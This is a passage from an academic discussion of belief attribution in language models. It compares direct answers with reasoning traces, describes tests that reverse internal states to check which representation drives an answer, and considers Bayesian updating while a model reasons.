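Uniformity requires one method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. This rules out the compromise of trusting direct answers on opinions and reasoned answers on calculations. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is a practical requirement that lets researchers read beliefs on subjects where they don't know the truth. They might accept a rule that states in advance which answer to use for each kind of question, if it also worked on new kinds of question.

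The standard of use, which requires the model to rely on a representation to produce its output, comes closest to the link between belief and action. To test this, researchers alter the state that seems to mark a statement as true and see whether the output changes accordingly. To compare the two answers in a similar way, a researcher could find the internal state that drives the direct answer, reverse it, and let the model write a full trace. If the answer after the trace also reversed, both answers would depend on one representation, and the trace would be drawing on a belief the model already had. Cox and colleagues' steering experiment would come close to this test if they stopped steering before the model wrote its answer.

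In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone, since models did little besides output text. Models now carry out long tasks as agents, so there is more behaviour to study. Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting capable models' answers weakens the doubt for questions of fact. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have refuted the demand for an internal representation, and they concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

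Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how a model's beliefs should change within a conversation. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns E should move from their old probability for P to their old probability for P given E:

P_new(P) = P_old(P | E)

A trace adds no outside evidence, so an ideal Bayesian would not change its probabilities while writing one. Real reasoners do learn from working things out, because they haven't already drawn every consequence of what they believe. So a model is justified in becoming much more confident about the cards as it writes out the shuffles. A large change on the dilemma is harder to justify when the trace only repeats considerations the model had already taken into account in its direct answer.
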